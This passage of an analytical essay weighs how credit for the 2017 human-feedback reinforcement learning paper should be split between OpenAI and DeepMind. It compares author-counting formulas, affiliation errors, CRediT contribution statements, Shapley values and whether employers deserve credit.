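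In *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams Revealed Through 1.6 Million LaTeX Files*, Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) used macros to infer who had written what. Macros are shortcuts that writers can define for themselves in LaTeX, a typesetting system many scientists use. If a paper contained a macro that one of its authors had used before, the researchers took this as a sign that the author had helped write the paper. In 76,749 computer science papers, contributions decreased down the author list. Across all fields, first authors contributed more to technical sections, such as methods and experiments, while last authors concentrated on introductions and discussions.

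This is reasonable evidence that Christiano's and Amodei's positions mean what they seem to mean. But macros mostly show who wrote the equations, not who programmed the reward model, and getting the 2017 paper's system to work was probably harder than writing about it.

Studies also disagree about how well the formulas fit. *Harmonic coauthor credit* (2013) reports that harmonic counting explained 97 percent of the variation in its data, compared with less than 40 percent for equal shares. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre found a much worse fit in 37,157 claims by applicants about their co-authored papers. Harmonic counting differed from the claimed share by an average of 22.7 percentage points, geometric counting by 20.2 and equal shares by 32.5. Some of that error comes from applicants exaggerating, so the formulas may be more accurate than they appear. The applicants were also early in their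 careers, so their claims are a poor guide to what a senior last author does.

A formula that was right on average could still be badly wrong about one paper. *The α-Index* (2026), which proposes another way to score bylines, warns that a low score for a senior author is a sign that more information is needed, not a claim about what that person contributed. The same caution applies to the 61 percent, which the harmonic rule predicts for any paper with this pattern of names and employers, whatever the six people did.

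### Moving one author

All the shares so far count Brown under OpenAI. A program that collects affiliations could easily miss the footnote in the conference version and place him at Google Brain instead. Alphabet, the parent company of both Google Brain and DeepMind, would then have four of the six authors.

Under harmonic counting, Brown takes his 14 percent with him, and OpenAI drops from 61 percent to 48 percent.

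| Rule | OpenAI, by place of work | DeepMind, by place of work | OpenAI, as printed | Alphabet, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 paper | 1 paper | 1 paper | 1 paper |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Arithmetic | 52% | 48% | 33% | 67% |
| Harmonic | 61% | 39% | 48% | 52% |
| Geometric | 65% | 35% | 52% | 48% |
| Rule of thirds | 75% | 25% | 67% | 33% |
| First author only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
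| Last author only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The latest online version lists no employer for Brown, which causes a different problem. Splitting credit equally then gives OpenAI two sixths and DeepMind three sixths, with one sixth unassigned. If a program drops Brown, DeepMind leads by three authors to two.

Counting Brown at OpenAI is clearly better because, according to the footnote, he did the work there. But large comparisons of institutions cover far too many papers for anyone to read every footnote, so a ranking could put either laboratory ahead on this paper without anyone making a deliberate choice.

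### What a contribution statement would have recorded

A contribution statement avoids much of this guesswork by listing what each author did. The best-known format, the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), divides the work into 14 roles, including having the idea (conceptualization), designing the method, writing software, running experiments (investigation), supervising, and obtaining funding.

The machine-learning paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) presents the result as a grid, with its eleven authors down the side and the 14 roles across the top. Marks in the grid show which roles each person had.

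A grid like this for the 2017 paper would fill some of the largest gaps in the record. The software column would show whether anyone at DeepMind wrote code for the system, and the investigation column would show who ran experiments. Martic's row would be especially useful because no surviving account describes his work. The funding and resources columns might also show which laboratory paid for the cloud machines.

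Such a grid would still not give percentages. If Brown and Martic both had a mark under software, a reader couldn't tell whether they wrote equal amounts or one of them fixed a few bugs. The reader would also have to decide whether designing the method deserves more credit than implementing it. The grid wouldn't separate the Atari experiments from the robot ones unless the authors added a note. It would also leave out the contractors who compared the clips, because they weren't authors.

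Statements can be biased too. Pei and colleagues point out that authors report their own contributions, and that the corresponding or senior author often decides what the statement says. In the Canadian data, people exaggerated their share even though their co-authors would probably never see the claims. Requiring six people to agree on a statement might make it more accurate, or only more polite.

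The 2017 paper could have included a contribution statement. CRediT already existed, and journals such as *Nature* had allowed such statements since the early 2000s. But customs vary widely between fields. According to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026), 22.5 percent of the 2024 publications with full text in one large database used CRediT roles, but contribution statements of any kind remain uncommon in research on visualization and human-computer interaction. The lack of a statement in the 2017 paper therefore does not suggest that anyone wanted to hide how the work was divided.

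### Asking what each laboratory added

Even a complete list of tasks would not show how much each laboratory mattered, because someone may do a lot of work that a colleague would otherwise have done just as well. The counterfactual contribution is meant to account for this.

Nuño Sempere argues in *Shapley values* (2019) that this measure fails when several parties are involved. His example is the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, and calculus seems to have had no inventor. If a project instead needs two people to succeed, each can claim the whole result, and their contributions add up to twice its value.

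Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. It is the average amount a party adds when it joins a project, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. The order matters because a party that joins late may add less if others have already done what it could do, or more if their work makes its contribution more useful.

Two laboratories can be placed in only two orders. Let the joint paper have a value of 1, let a be the value of what OpenAI would have produced alone, and let b be the same for DeepMind. The values a and b could represent weaker papers or the chance of producing an equally good one.

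- If OpenAI joins first, it adds a, and DeepMind then adds 1 − a.
- If DeepMind joins first, it adds b, and OpenAI then adds 1 − b.

The averages are

OpenAI = (a + 1 − b) / 2

DeepMind = (b + 1 − a) / 2

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI alone could have achieved 0.8 of the result (a = 0.8) and DeepMind alone 0.3 (b = 0.3). OpenAI's Shapley share is then (0.8 + 1 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.75, and DeepMind's is 0.25. Their counterfactual contributions are lower, at 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for OpenAI and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for DeepMind, and add up to 0.9. The missing 0.1 is work that either laboratory could have done alone, so neither was essential for it.

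| Assumption | Counterfactual contributions (OpenAI, DeepMind) | Shapley shares (OpenAI, DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, b = 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Neither could have done it alone (a = 0, b = 0) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Either could have done it alone (a = 1, b = 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The Shapley shares depend only on the difference between a and b, so two people could disagree completely about whether the collaboration was necessary and still divide the credit the same way, as the last two rows show. Anyone who gives OpenAI more than half has to argue that OpenAI would have done better alone than DeepMind would have.

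There is some evidence on that point, but not enough to estimate a and b. Christiano had a plan and a manager who supported it, which suggests that a was well above zero. Leike says he had reached the same general idea independently, which suggests that b was also well above zero.

### Objections to Shapley shares

Each laboratory's share also depends on who counts as a party. Sempere gives the example of a charity donation that saves a life only if four parties all contribute, so each gets a quarter of the credit. The 2017 experiments likewise needed simulators. If the makers of ALE and MuJoCo count as parties, and the paper could not have existed without all four, each laboratory's share falls from a half to a quarter, even though its own work is the same.

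The split also depends on whether credit is divided among individuals or laboratories. Suppose the paper had needed two particular people at OpenAI and one at DeepMind, and that anyone could have replaced the other three authors. Dividing credit among individuals gives the three essential people a third each, so OpenAI gets two thirds. If the laboratories are the units instead, each gets half because both are equally essential. Sempere discusses this problem in a sequel, *Shapley Values II* (2020), and notes that parties can gain credit by splitting up.

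In the same essay he concedes that the Shapley value does not account for effort. In one of his examples, a man hears about a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and telephones a woman who supplies all the money and work. In another version, the caller supplies half of each. The caller gets the same share in both versions, because the project would not have happened without the call. By this standard, a laboratory that made one indispensable introduction in 2017 would deserve as much credit as one whose staff spent months debugging. Few people would consider that a fair way to credit research.

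A deeper objection is that credit shouldn't come in shares at all. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects the view that each participant is responsible for a fixed fraction of a joint result. He argues that people should judge an act by the difference it makes, and also by whether it belongs to a set of acts that together do good or harm.

In Sempere's example, the rule for dividing credit changes which projects two donors fund. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both consider only their counterfactual contribution, each prefers the joint project, because it would fail without them and they can claim all 15. The total value is then 15, when it could have been 20. With Shapley shares, each would get only 7.5 from the joint project and would choose the separate one.

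But if Bob has already paid for the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice does more good by joining him, because she adds 15 rather than 10. Critics of Sempere's essay have used this case against it. His defenders reply that a correct calculation would treat Bob's payment as a fixed part of the situation. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the problems Sempere himself lists.

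A DeepMind manager deciding in early 2017 whether to let Leike join the project needed to know what his time would add, so the counterfactual question was the right one. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit after the fact because its shares add up to the whole, but calculating it requires a and b, which nobody measured.

### Whether to credit the employer

All of these rules can assign a person's share of the credit to their employer. It is not obvious that they should, since most of the six authors later left the laboratory where they did the work, and some might have done it elsewhere.

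One argument for crediting employers is that they took a risk. OpenAI paid Christiano, a theorist, to spend months on a method that most researchers he spoke to considered impractical, and DeepMind did much the same with Leike. Employers also bring people together. Amodei was able to persuade Christiano to use real human feedback from the start because OpenAI had made him Christiano's manager.

Consistency is another reason to credit employers. People hold a company responsible when its product does harm, and they would not accept the excuse that its engineers could have built the same thing for a competitor. If employers take the blame for their staff's work, it seems fair that they also get some of the credit.

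But an employer can benefit from ideas it had no part in. Christiano was writing about human evaluation before he worked at OpenAI. Many institutions could also have afforded the experiments, which weakens any claim to credit based on a laboratory's resources. An employer keeps the reputation from a piece of work even after the researchers leave and take their knowledge with them. OpenAI still gets credit for the paper, although all three people who did the work there have left.

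Sempere's essay includes a calculation that can make either side look right. An organisation has one job to fill, and any of n otherwise idle applicants could do it equally well. The organisation gets n/(n + 1) of the credit, because it adds nothing only when it comes first in the order of joining, before any applicant. With three applicants, it gets 75 percent and each applicant gets about 8 percent. (For seven applicants Sempere gives the organisation 85.71 percent, but that is the figure for six. The correct one is 87.5.)

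Conversely, if only one researcher can do the work and any of n employers could support it, the researcher gets n/(n + 1) of the credit. With two possible employers, the researcher gets two thirds and each employer gets a sixth, including the one that never hired the researcher. Crediting that employer is absurd, but the calculation does show that the argument is about scarcity. An employer deserves more credit when good researchers are easy to find and places willing to support them are rare.

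In early 2017 both laboratories' safety teams were tiny, and a university post would not have been as good for Leike, who had left Oxford to do experiments. This supports giving both laboratories some credit as employers. It is a weaker reason to favour one over the other, because each was probably the best alternative for the other's staff. If OpenAI had turned Christiano away, DeepMind would have been an obvious place for him to apply, as OpenAI would have been for Leike, who eventually went there.
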